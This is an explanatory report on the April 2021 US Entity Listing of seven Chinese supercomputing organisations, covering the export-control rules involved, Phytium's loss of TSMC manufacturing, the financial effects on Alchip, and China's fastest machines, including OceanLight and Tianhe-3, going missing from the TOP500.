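# The April 2021 US Entity Listing of Seven Chinese Supercomputing Organisations

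## What did the United States do in April 2021, and to whom?

On 8 April 2021 the US Department of Commerce added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may not receive items covered by US export law without a licence. Three design processors. The other four are national supercomputing centres, state institutions that run very large computers for researchers, companies and government bodies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, linked all seven to China's military. The department had already listed Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2015 and 2019, and much broader US controls on chips followed in October 2022. In June 2026 LineShine, a machine that one of the seven built and houses, entered the main public ranking of supercomputers at No. 1.

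That ranking, the TOP500, appears every June and November and lists the 500 fastest machines among those that their owners or makers submit. Its test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), times a computer on one task, solving a very large system of linear equations. For n equations in n unknowns, the method takes roughly (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. Speeds are usually given in petaflop/s (a thousand trillion operations a second) or exaflop/s (a million trillion). An "exascale" machine reaches at least one exaflop/s.

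Sunway TaihuLight, at the national centre in Wuxi, solved a system of about 12.3 million equations in some 3.7 hours, a rate of 93 petaflop/s, and held No. 1 in the ranking through 2016 and 2017. By June 2019 it had slipped to third, according to *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. China still had the most machines in the ranking then, with 219 systems to the United States' 116, according to Meng and Chen's *What you need to know about the Chinese supercomputer firms*.

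### How a listing works

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS uses to control what leaves the United States and where it goes afterwards. An item "subject to the EAR" is any commodity, software or technology over which the United States claims authority under its export law. American goods remain subject to the EAR abroad, and some foreign goods are also covered. Winston & Strawn's Chinese-language client alert *五家超级计算机领域的中国企业/机构被美国列入实体名单* (2019) describes two kinds of covered foreign goods: those with a large share of US-origin content, and certain goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software.

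Whether the rules cover a chip from a Taiwanese factory depends on what went into it. Dorsey & Whitney's *BIS Sanctions Seven Chinese Supercomputer Firms* (2021) raised this within days of the listing. Much of the chip production took place at a foundry (a contract chip factory) outside the United States, and the law firm expected the listing's effect to depend on how far the seven organisations' supply chains relied on US technology.

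Under the listing, a supplier of any nationality, anywhere, needs a licence from BIS to send an item subject to the EAR to any of the seven organisations, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a single country. It also applies when a listed organisation is only the purchaser or an intermediate recipient. A dealer in Wuxi who resells an American server to the supercomputing centre in the same city needs a licence, just as an exporter in California does.

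The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), a three-page rule, took effect on 8 April and appeared in the Federal Register the next day as 86 FR 18437. It requires a licence to supply the listed organisations with any item subject to the EAR, from ordinary office equipment to advanced chips. BIS also withdrew every licence exception, the standing permissions that otherwise let exporters ship certain goods without an individual application. Applications face a presumption of denial, so BIS will normally refuse them, though an applicant may still try to persuade the agency.

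A savings clause allowed shipments already aboard a carrier on 8 April, under an actual order, to continue to their destination under the previous rules. It did not cover ordered goods still in a warehouse.

The End-User Review Committee made the decision. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It adds an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to modify or remove one, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list indefinitely. To add an entry, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. An organisation can therefore be listed before it has done anything against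 those interests, and the standard of proof is far lower than in a criminal trial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to give notice or invite comment. It had explained in an earlier rule, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), that advance warning would give targets a reason to rush to acquire US goods, or to set up new aliases and addresses, before the restriction began.

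### The seven organisations

By function, three of the seven listed entities are chip designers and four are computing centres, though headlines and law-firm notes often called all seven "firms". *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, instead counted two chipmakers, Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics, and grouped the Shanghai design centre with the four computing centres as non-profit public institutions. BIS gave aliases and addresses for each of the seven but named no owners.

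| Name in the rule | Type | Owner or parent | Aliases in the rule | Best-known chip or machine by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin Phytium Information Technology | Chip designer | China Electronics Corp., a state conglomerate | Phytium; Phytium Technology; Tianjin Feiteng Information Technology | FT-1500 and FT-2000 processor series |
| Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Chip designer | Public institution; no owner in the rule | Shenwei Micro; Shanghai High-Performance IC Design Center | SW26010, the processor of Sunway TaihuLight |
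| Sunway Microelectronics | Chip designer | No owner in the rule | Chengdu Shenwei Technology; Chengdu Sunway Technology | Sunway multi-core processors for general sale |
| National Supercomputing Center Jinan | State computing centre | Shandong Academy of Sciences | Shandong Computing Center; NSCC-JN | Sunway BlueLight |
| National Supercomputing Center Shenzhen | State computing centre | Shenzhen city government | The National Supercomputing Shenzhen Center; Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center; NSCC-SZ | Nebulae |
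| National Supercomputing Center Wuxi | State computing centre | Public centre under Tsinghua University's management | NSCC-WX | Sunway TaihuLight |
| National Supercomputer Center Zhengzhou | State computing centre | Zhengzhou University | NSCC-ZZ | Songshan |

The names are easy to confuse. "Sunway" and "Shenwei" are two spellings of one Chinese name, and BIS used versions of it for two different organisations, one in Shanghai and one in Chengdu. The entry for Sunway Microelectronics refers to Chengdu Shenwei Technology, and both of its addresses are in Chengdu. Shenzhen Sunway Communication Co., Ltd, a publicly traded maker of antennas and other components, is a separate business whose Chinese name is Xinwei. One alias of the listed supercomputing centre in Shenzhen is "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", which a supplier could mistake for a commercial data centre.

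Sources also differ on who developed TaihuLight's processor. Technical descriptions of the machine usually credit the Shanghai design centre, while CGTN credited the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military-owned institute that BIS had listed in 2019.

Phytium was the most commercial of the group, and most of its chips were not in supercomputers. Caixin reported that it delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, up from 200,000 the year before, and that about 80 per cent went to government clients. Local authorities were building computer systems for public services at the time and wanted Chinese parts in them.

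The April 2021 rule covered the seven organisations under their names and aliases, but had no general provision covering companies they owned. BIS introduced one only in September 2025, with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically restricts any company in which listed entities own 50 per cent or more. It suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

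### The official reason

BIS gave the same explanation for all seven organisations. It said they had procured US-origin items for activities contrary to US interests, and that those activities supported Chinese military actors, a "destabilizing" modernisation of China's forces, "and/or" programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", a reader cannot tell whether a given centre had a part in weapons of mass destruction or only sold computing time to a military customer. BIS published no evidence on any individual entity and did not identify any machine, customer or purchase.

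The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), was somewhat more definite. It described the seven as involved with *building* supercomputers that military actors use. In it, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to many, perhaps almost all, modern weapons, and gave as examples nuclear weapons and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The word "hypersonic" does not appear in the rule.

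The committee may well have had classified evidence. But outsiders have to take its case against, for example, the Jinan centre on trust, which was less true of the earlier rounds.

### The listings of 2015 and 2019

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, together with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS said it did so because NUDT had used US-origin processors and boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which the US government believed served "nuclear explosive activities". The terms were milder than those of 2021, because BIS promised to review licence applications for these four case by case, with no presumption of denial.

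The second round took effect on 24 June 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute as the three leaders of China's push towards exascale computing. BIS wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military users. The Jiangnan Institute belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff. BIS also listed the chip company Higon and two related Chengdu firms, saying that Sugon's ownership ties to them created a risk. All five new entries carried a presumption of denial, as NUDT's did by then. BIS also added an alias and four addresses to NUDT's entry because the university had kept buying under another name after 2015.

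The 2021 rule seems to have been an effort to fill gaps in earlier listings. The organisations that led all three exascale projects were already on the Entity List. BIS mostly added chip designers and the centres that house the machines, bringing the number of listed national centres to seven. By then, NUDT had faced a licence requirement for six years, and Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute for nearly two, which complicates attributing any later shortage to the April 2021 rule.

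The seven organisations were the first Chinese additions to the Entity List under the Biden administration, as Baker McKenzie noted. The Trump administration had already been about to list Phytium and several others in late 2020 but ran out of time, former officials told the Washington Post.

### Phytium and the hypersonics laboratory

On 7 April, the day before the listing, the Post published its investigation, *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology*. Nakashima and Shih (2021) reported that Phytium chips powered a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), a military-run complex in Sichuan where scientists work on hypersonic weapons. CARDC had been on the Entity List since 1999, but Phytium was not on it and could still buy products barred to CARDC. Phytium designed its processors with American software. The Taiwanese company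 Alchip handled the final stage of design, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the world's most advanced chips, produced them. Nakashima and Shih stated that the trade was legal.

The Post's reporters had strong public evidence that CARDC used Phytium chips, but weaker evidence that it used them for hypersonic design. In papers published in 2018 and 2019, CARDC scientists described their supercomputer and stated that their calculations ran on Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips. The papers did not discuss weapons research. The reporters inferred the hypersonic work from what CARDC is known to do and from interviews with former US officials and Western analysts, many of whom would not give their names. The inference is reasonable, because developers of a hypersonic missile must compare hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Iain Boyd, an engineer at the University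 of Colorado, told the Post that this work could take a decade without supercomputers.

According to business records, China Electronics Corp., the Tianjin city government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin founded Phytium as a joint venture in August 2014. BIS listed the Tianjin centre and NUDT, which runs it, six months after Phytium's founding. Phytium itself remained unlisted for another six years and bought American design tools throughout that time.

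TSMC and Alchip both cautiously disputed the military link. TSMC told the Post that it knew of no TSMC product destined for military use, and in a longer statement to the Taipei Times (2021) it pointed to its system for reviewing shipments and following up abnormal transactions. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said that to the government's knowledge none of the end uses was military. Alchip relied on assurances from its customer, Phytium, which had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use and had told Alchip that the two series were for commercial servers and personal computers.

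These denials do not really rebut the evidence. TSMC spoke only about what it knew, and Phytium's promise cannot show where its chips went after it sold them. Ou Si-fu, of a think tank that Taiwan's defence ministry co-founded, told the Taipei Times that military use is hard to trace because buyers can get such chips off the shelf for one purpose and use them for another. Nakashima and Shih also found a 2018 Alchip news release that mentioned work with "China's National Supercomputing Center", which had by then been on the Entity List for three years.

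The Post article makes a fair case against Phytium but no comparable case against the other six organisations. It cannot have prompted the listing, because the proposal was already pending at the Commerce Department when the article was published.

### Beijing's response

On 9 April, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian responded by accusing Washington of abusing the idea of national security to preserve a scientific monopoly and hold back China's development. He said China had become a front runner in supercomputing through its own innovation despite a long US blockade, and that more pressure would only make it more determined. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 9, 2021* (2021), he promises "necessary countermeasures" but names none. The Associated Press' *China criticizes US sanctions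 expanding to cover computer makers* (2021) noted that similar earlier warnings had often led to nothing.

The news agency also objected that China's record-setting machines used American processors. NUDT did build Tianhe-2 with US parts, but TaihuLight supports Zhao's side, since it took first place with processors designed in China.

China's commerce ministry called on the United States to stop at once and said its actions gravely threatened global supply chains. Of the listed organisations, only Phytium commented. A representative told Caixin that the company was assessing the impact. An engineer at Phytium's parent company, speaking anonymously, predicted that the listing would not affect Phytium for one to two years, according to CGTN's *China will take necessary measures to uphold rights of Chinese companies* (2021). On 13 April, five days after the rule took effect, Alchip announced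 that it had halted shipments to Phytium, the Taipei Times (2021) reported.

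## Did the listing cut Phytium off from TSMC?

Phytium appears to have lost access to TSMC's factories within a week of the April 2021 listing, although US law probably did not require TSMC to stop supplying it until October 2022. A processor that TSMC made in Taiwan for a customer in Tianjin was not a US export, so the listing applied to it only if one of two rules made it subject to the EAR.

### When US law covers a Taiwanese chip

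Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent for China. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Trade Alert* gives the same figure for Russia and Belarus under the normal de minimis rules.

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a processor module for $400, and the module contains $60 worth of controlled American components. The US share is 60/400, or 15 per cent, so under this rule the company may sell the module to a listed customer without a BIS licence. If the American components were worth $120, the share would be 30 per cent and the company would need a licence. American factory machines and design software do not count, because they are not part of the module. A TSMC processor may therefore have very little American content under the rule, even if nobody could have made it without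 American tools.

The foreign direct product rule puts a foreign-made item under the EAR because its makers used US technology, software or equipment. BIS has written several versions, each for particular products, customers or uses. The important one in April 2021 was for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing restricted sales by American suppliers but did not stop Huawei from buying commercially available chips made abroad, according to Reuters in *US China hawks seek to cut sales of chipmaking tools to Beijing*. In May 2020 the Commerce Department therefore expanded the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, and in August it widened the restrictions and listed 38 more Huawei affiliates. Wang reports in *MediaTek falls on new Huawei curbs* that shares in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that supplied Huawei, fell nearly 10 per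 cent in a day. BIS marks the entries that the expanded rule covers with "footnote 1".

Phytium's entry did not carry footnote 1 in April 2021, and BIS did not publicly explain why. The day after the listing, Caixin pointed out that Huawei had been treated differently. That month, two Republicans in Congress, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul, wrote to Raimondo asking her to add the footnote to Phytium's entry and to extend the rule to every Chinese company that designed chips for foundries to make at 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing technology). McCaul and 15 other Republicans asked again for a broad extension in October 2021, as The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* reported. So BIS knew about the gap early on but left it open for another year.

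Even without the footnote, the listing restricted Phytium's access to electronic design automation tools, the American chip-design software it relied on. In their letter, reproduced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, the two Republicans noted that a listing would limit sales of these tools. American suppliers now needed a licence to sell Phytium more of the software, wherever the company planned to have its chips made.

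### Caution or legal duty?

Two anonymous sources gave seemingly opposite accounts of TSMC's position. Caixin reported on 9 April that a person familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg the listing would not stop Phytium from buying from TSMC. Days later, another unnamed person told the South China Morning Post that TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium but would complete those placed before the listing (Feng and Pan, *US-China tech war*). TSMC declined to comment to the newspaper beyond saying that it would "abide by all the laws and regulations as always" and follow the export restrictions. It told Reuters that it could not confirm the suspension.

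Both sources may have been right, since Bloomberg's described what the rules allowed and the newspaper's described what TSMC was doing. If so, TSMC stopped taking new orders out of caution. Its plan to finish existing orders also suggests that it thought the law left it a choice. If Phytium's processors had been subject to the EAR, TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver those orders too, because the savings clause protected only goods already aboard a carrier on 8 April. But this evidence comes from a single anonymous source, and TSMC never published its legal reasoning.

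The China Project reached the same conclusion six months later. It stated flatly that TSMC had no obligation to stop, because BIS had not extended the foreign direct product rule to Phytium. It attributed the halt to how it would look for a Taiwanese company to make processors for computers that might help design weapons for use against Taiwan. The legal argument fits the text of the rules well. The political explanation is plausible, particularly because the halt came so soon after the Washington Post's investigation, but the article cites no statement from TSMC to support it.

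There was also an ordinary commercial reason to be careful, because a chip that is outside the EAR when it leaves a foreign factory can come under it later if it passes through the United States. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Settles with Semiconductor Developer* describes how this happened to the chip company AOS. Its outside lawyers had advised that foreign-made products with little enough controlled US content needed no licence for Huawei. AOS then sent four shipments of samples from the United States to its own facility in China and passed them on to Huawei. This broke the rules because anything exported from the United States is subject to the EAR, wherever it was made.

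A supplier that was unsure could, in principle, apply for a licence. Mi-Yong Kim, a former Commerce Department official who had chaired the interagency committee that settles disputed applications, said in December 2021 that a listing does not forbid business with a company. In an interview with Lee in *How Do Taiwanese Businesses Avoid Risks amidst U.S.-China Tensions?*, she said that an application costs nothing, takes around 30 days on average, and often succeeds. This was general advice to Taiwanese companies, but Phytium's suppliers faced a presumption of denial. That made applying much less attractive, and a refusal would have settled whether they could go on selling.

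### What Alchip lost

The clearest financial evidence comes from Alchip, the Taipei company that was the intermediary between Phytium and TSMC. Alchip prepares its customers' designs for manufacture, arranges production and sells them the finished chips. Phytium was its biggest customer, accounting for roughly NT$2.8 billion (some US$97 million), or about 39 per cent, of its 2020 revenue of NT$7.08 billion.

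On 13 April, Alchip announced that it had stopped planned production and shipments for Phytium, and warned that this could lower its 2021 revenue by as much as 25 per cent, the Taipei Times reported. This went further than TSMC's reported response, and it is not clear how TSMC could have completed Phytium's earlier orders if the company that managed production had stopped everything.

Alchip's shares fell by about the daily limit of 10 per cent in session after session. By 15 April, a week after the listing, they had dropped 40.8 per cent, from NT$902 to NT$534, according to the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes. Foreign analysts estimated that Phytium had provided half of Alchip's revenue from mass production, as opposed to design work, and thought this side of the business would struggle to recover for one or two years.

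Alchip stopped shipments to its largest customer before it knew whether the law required it to. It was collecting "detailed documents" so that its American lawyers could determine whether the products were subject to the EAR, and said it would obtain a BIS permit if it needed one, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new U.S. rules* (2021). Alchip does not seem to have published the lawyers' answer or announced that shipments had resumed. The answer could have settled the de minimis question, because Alchip had records of what went into each chip.

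The analysts were wrong about Alchip's business. In September 2021, Alchip (2021) reported record revenue of US$97.4 million for the second quarter, which began a week before the listing. Revenue was up 77 per cent from a year earlier, and the company credited record mass production, which the analysts had expected to suffer. Revenue then slipped to US$91.4 million in the third quarter and US$89.2 million in the fourth. Alchip (2022) reported full-year revenue of US$372 million, up 55.4 per cent from 2020, and net profit of US$53 million, up 88.2 per cent.

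The listing cost Alchip's shareholders a great deal in April, but it had no visible effect on the company's sales for the year. After the halt, Alchip had promised growth of at least 20 per cent. Its revenue exceeded even the US$320 million to US$330 million that analysts had projected before the listing, when they still expected Phytium's orders. Demand for artificial intelligence chips made up for the loss, in large part through high-volume 7-nanometre products. Alchip might have earned still more with Phytium, and the decline in the second half of the year may reflect the missing orders, but its annual results statement does not mention Phytium.

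On 24 November 2021 the Commerce Department listed another of Alchip's Chinese customers, Hunan Goke Microelectronics, and Alchip's shares again fell by the daily limit, according to Lee.

On the mainland, the listing hit China Greatwall Technology, a state-controlled computer maker that owned 35 per cent of Phytium. Its shares fell by the 10 per cent daily limit on 9 April before closing 8.44 per cent down, at 13.46 yuan. *China Greatwall Tech Plunges as Supercomputer Unit Is Added to US Blacklist* (Liao, 2021) predicted only a limited effect on Phytium, because it held a perpetual licence to Armv8, the British company Arm's specification of the instructions a processor must carry out. The licence protected Phytium's right to design chips, but Phytium still depended on Taiwan to manufacture them.

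### Footnote 4

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which is best known for limiting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for the whole of China. The rule also added a new mark, footnote 4, to the entries of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, effective 21 October. The 28 include all seven organisations from April 2021, the four from the 2015 round and the five from 2019. Among the other twelve are the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and several universities.

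Footnote 4 works in three steps:

1. *The product.* A foreign-made item qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also qualifies if it comes from a factory, or from a major piece of factory equipment, that is itself such a product.
2. *The customer.* The supplier must know that an organisation with the footnote is a party to the transaction or has one of several other specified connections with the item.
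3. *The licence.* If both conditions hold, the item is subject to the EAR and the supplier needs a licence. BIS decides the application under the policy in the customer's own entry, which for the seven is a presumption of denial.

The $60 of American components in the invented module make up 15 per cent of its value, which is below the de minimis threshold. Before 21 October 2022, its maker could therefore have sold it to Phytium without a licence, provided that no other rule covered it. Since then, the maker has needed a licence regardless of that percentage if the factory made the module's processor with American equipment. TSMC cannot practically avoid such equipment. The China Project described American tools as critical and irreplaceable in TSMC's production of advanced chips.

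This turned a foundry's decision about risk into a legal obligation. Footnote 4 has no minimum computing speed, so even a modest processor for an office computer needs a licence if Phytium is the customer. The same rule also restricts parts for any Chinese supercomputer, whoever owns it, that can reach 100 petaflop/s at double precision (calculations with 64-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet. That restriction would not have covered Phytium's office chips.

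BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are not made in the United States, and that "more conventional export control measures would not effectively limit the U.S. contribution" to advanced computing at these organisations. An ordinary Entity List entry is a conventional measure, so this explanation is probably the best evidence that the 2021 listing had not, on its own, legally barred TSMC from making Phytium's chips. For about eighteen months, Phytium's trouble at TSMC came from the listing and its suppliers' caution. From 21 October 2022, a separate and much stronger rule would have stopped the trade anyway, so trouble after that date cannot be blamed on the listing alone.

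The Affiliates Rule could extend these restrictions to Phytium's subsidiaries. The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners to reach its 50 per cent threshold, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains, so it would cover a company owned 30 per cent by Phytium and 25 per cent by another listed organisation. It does not extend Phytium's restrictions to its shareholders, such as China Greatwall. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the date the rule returns, unless BIS extends the suspension or withdraws the rule first.

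### Phytium since the listing

Phytium kept selling processors after the listing. In December 2024 it announced that it had shipped more than 10 million in total, according to DIGITIMES's *China's domestic CPU makers ascend to prominence*. It had delivered 1.7 million in 2019 and 2020 together and presumably few before that, so it shipped around 8 million in the next four years. That is about 2 million a year, compared with 1.5 million in 2020, its best year before the listing. The total is Phytium's own figure, and it does not separate new designs from old ones or show how many of the chips came from stock that TSMC had made before the halt.

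Phytium also released new products. TrendForce's *China's Phytium Hits 10 Million CPU Sales* (2024) mentions the FTC870, with performance comparable to Arm's Neoverse N2 server design, and the D3000, a desktop processor for offices. The state remained Phytium's most important customer, and the Chinese government blocks Intel and AMD processors in its own operations. TrendForce notes that state purchases give Chinese chipmakers money to reinvest in research. Because Phytium sold its chips in a protected market, its sales are little evidence of how they compare with foreign ones. Many observers still put Chinese processors about ten years behind the latest American technology.

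The manufacturer of Phytium's newer chips is undisclosed. TrendForce names neither a foundry nor a manufacturing process for the D3000 or the FTC870, so outsiders cannot tell how well Phytium has replaced TSMC. The obvious domestic candidate is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, which The China Project described in 2021 as stuck at the 10-to-14-nanometre generations. A move to SMIC would not have taken Phytium outside US law, because Footnote 4 also applies to transfers within China. A Chinese foundry that uses American equipment needs a BIS licence to supply Phytium, just as TSMC does, though BIS would find such a sale far harder to detect.

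## Why did China's fastest machines disappear from the TOP500?

China's fastest new machines were already missing from the TOP500 in June 2019, almost two years before the April 2021 listing, so their absence did not begin with the listing. The listing may have given Chinese officials another reason to keep quiet about the exascale machines that followed, but the evidence for this is testimony, some of it anonymous, and the timing fits only loosely.

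### How machines enter and leave the ranking

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary. Jack Dongarra, the University of Tennessee computer scientist who introduced the Linpack test and co-founded the ranking, explained in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that operators run High-Performance Linpack (HPL) and send the result to the TOP500 website. The Next Platform (2025) noted that some owners run HPL while setting up a computer but never submit the score, so the list omits large machines in many countries besides China.

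A machine then stays on the list until its owner retires it or 500 faster machines displace it. The cut-off for 500th place rose from 1.02 petaflop/s in June 2019 (TOP500, 2019) to 2.66 petaflop/s in June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). A 2-petaflop/s computer that qualified easily in 2019 would be off the list by 2026, even if it were still in daily use. A country's count therefore shrinks if owners there submit no new machines.

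A country's number of entries also depends on how keen manufacturers are to be listed, so it is a poor measure of computing power. The three manufacturers with the most entries in November 2019 were Lenovo (174), Sugon (71) and Inspur (65), all of them Chinese. HPCwire, a trade publication, wrote that most of Lenovo's new entries in November 2022 were cloud systems "creatively carved up to maximize total listings".

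### When did China withdraw?

Articles date China's "withdrawal" from the TOP500 to anywhere between 2016 and 2023, largely because they treat three developments as one. Operators began withholding the country's fastest machines. Some years later, Chinese owners stopped submitting new machines of any size. Meanwhile, the number of Chinese entries fell as old machines dropped off the list.

| List | Chinese systems | Change |
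|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 219 | |
| November 2019 | 227 | +8 |
| June 2020 | 226 | −1 |
| November 2020 | 212 | −14 |
| June 2021 | 186 | −26 |
| November 2021 | 173 | −13 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 0 |
| November 2022 | 162 | −11 |
| June 2023 | 134 | −28 |
| November 2023 | 104 | −30 |
| June 2024 | 80 | −24 |
| November 2024 | 63 | −17 |
| June 2025 | 47 | −16 |
| November 2025 | 40 | −7 |
| June 2026 | 30 | −10 |
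| November 2026 | 18 | −12 |

Counts for some lists differ by one or two. For June 2026, the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives 30 and another gives 31.

The earliest dates given for all three developments are wrong. Balci (2026), in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, wrote that China had submitted no new supercomputer since 2016, and insideHPC, a trade site, dated the end of its participation to 2017. But the number of Chinese systems on the list rose from 171 in November 2016, according to TOP500, to 227 three years later, which required new submissions. The two dates probably come from TaihuLight's first and last years at No. 1.

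China had begun withholding its fastest machines from the TOP500 by June 2019. Sugon had a new computer, Shuguang, that was reportedly more than 50 per cent faster than the best American machines, but China did not enter it, according to TechNode's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*. The American leader, Summit, had an HPL score of about 149 petaflop/s, so Shuguang would probably have scored more than 220 and taken first place. China continued to submit ordinary machines, and its count on the list rose by eight over the next six months.

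Tom's Hardware dates the change to around 2021. Two exascale machines were missing from the list that year. They were by far the most important omissions, but the practice of leaving machines off the list was older. In 2022 a Chinese scientist said that the country's supercomputing institutions had stopped submitting data. That may have been true of the institutions he had in mind, but HPCwire reported that the November 2022 list still included two new Chinese systems, both made by Lenovo.

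TechSpot (2026) dates the disappearance to 2023, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) similarly described LineShine's debut as a return after three years. That date is correct for new submissions of any size. The June 2023 list had no new Chinese machine, according to Hsiao's *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*. A year later, TOP500 observed that China "did not report a single new machine" (quoted in insideHPC's *At ISC 2024*, 2024).

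LineShine ended the gap in June 2026. The November 2026 list added a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that China's total still fell to 18, seventh in the world. Only 27 machines joined the November list, so 27 left, at least 13 of them Chinese.

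### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The two exascale machines missing from the TOP500 in 2021 were Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. The Next Platform reported that November that both had exceeded one exaflop/s on the HPL benchmark in March. Japan's Fugaku was the official No. 1 at the time, at 442 petaflop/s. The first exascale machine on the list was the American Frontier, which entered more than a year after the Chinese tests.

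OceanLight, in Qingdao, is the successor to TaihuLight and uses processors from the same Sunway family. Tianhe-3 continues NUDT's Tianhe line, and The Next Platform linked it to Phytium's processor designs. Both machines were far larger than their predecessors, but neither had a wholly new architecture. Phytium and two Sunway chip designers were among the seven organisations that BIS listed in April 2021, but the Qingdao centre was not.

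According to Data Center Dynamics, David Kahaner, director of the Asian Technology Information Program, has put OceanLight at 1.05 exaflop/s sustained and 1.3 at peak (the hardware's theoretical maximum), and Tianhe-3 at 1.3 sustained and 1.7 at peak. On these figures, OceanLight reached 81 per cent of its peak and Tianhe-3 76 per cent. TaihuLight reached 74 per cent on HPL, so the claims are at least plausible.

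News of the machines came out gradually. In April 2021 a contact at a Chinese facility told The Next Platform about the results off the record, and was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised abroad. The publication confirmed both machines in late October. The teams had also submitted papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award for scientific work on supercomputers. These papers showed that the machines existed and worked by reporting how fast particular programs ran, including a quantum simulation on the Sunway machine, but they gave no HPL score.

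Dongarra's statements became firmer over time. In June 2021 he mentioned only rumours of at least one exascale machine and guessed that China was "holding back", according to insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021). A year later he was sure that OceanLight and Tianhe-3 existed, because researchers had published papers about using them. But TOP500 had received no benchmark runs, and he called their performance "a mystery".

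He later said that China had at least three machines of 1.3 to 1.7 exaflop/s, plus one of 2 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. The 1.3 and 1.7 figures match the peak speeds Kahaner gave for OceanLight and Tianhe-3, so the two men may have been using the same information.

### China's own top-100 list

The Chinese Society of Computer Science publishes a list of the country's 100 fastest supercomputers, but it omits the exascale machines too. The fastest machine on the 2024 list was an unnamed computer from 2023 at an unspecified centre, with an HPL score of 487.94 petaflop/s. TaihuLight, by then eight years old, still came fourth.

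Tom's Hardware calculated that all 100 machines had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflop/s. By Kahaner's figures, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 alone would sustain 2.35 exaflop/s. The list therefore probably leaves out more computing power than it includes.

Data Center Dynamics reported no new systems in the 2024 edition of China's own Top 100 list, while insideHPC found two small ones. The list's total performance had grown by about 8 petaflop/s since 2023, which supports insideHPC's count. Growth had been faster before that. Of the top 50 machines on the previous edition, 21 dated from 2021 to 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*. Chinese organisations were still building large computers, many probably fast enough for the TOP500, while their submissions dried up.

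### Estimating OceanLight's speed

Asia Financial, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said a scientific paper described the newer Sunway supercomputer as having 39 million cores, the parts of a chip that do the processing. Multiplying that number by a plausible speed per core gives a rough check on the 1.05 exaflop/s that Kahaner reported.

TaihuLight's performance gives a lower bound. Its 10,649,600 cores reached 93.015 petaflop/s on HPL, or about 8.7 billion operations a second each. At that rate, 39 million cores would reach 0.34 exaflop/s. This is surely too low, because it assumes that Sunway did not improve its cores in five years. To reach 1.05 exaflop/s, each core would need to be about three times as fast. Doubling the operations per clock cycle and raising the clock speed by half would be enough.

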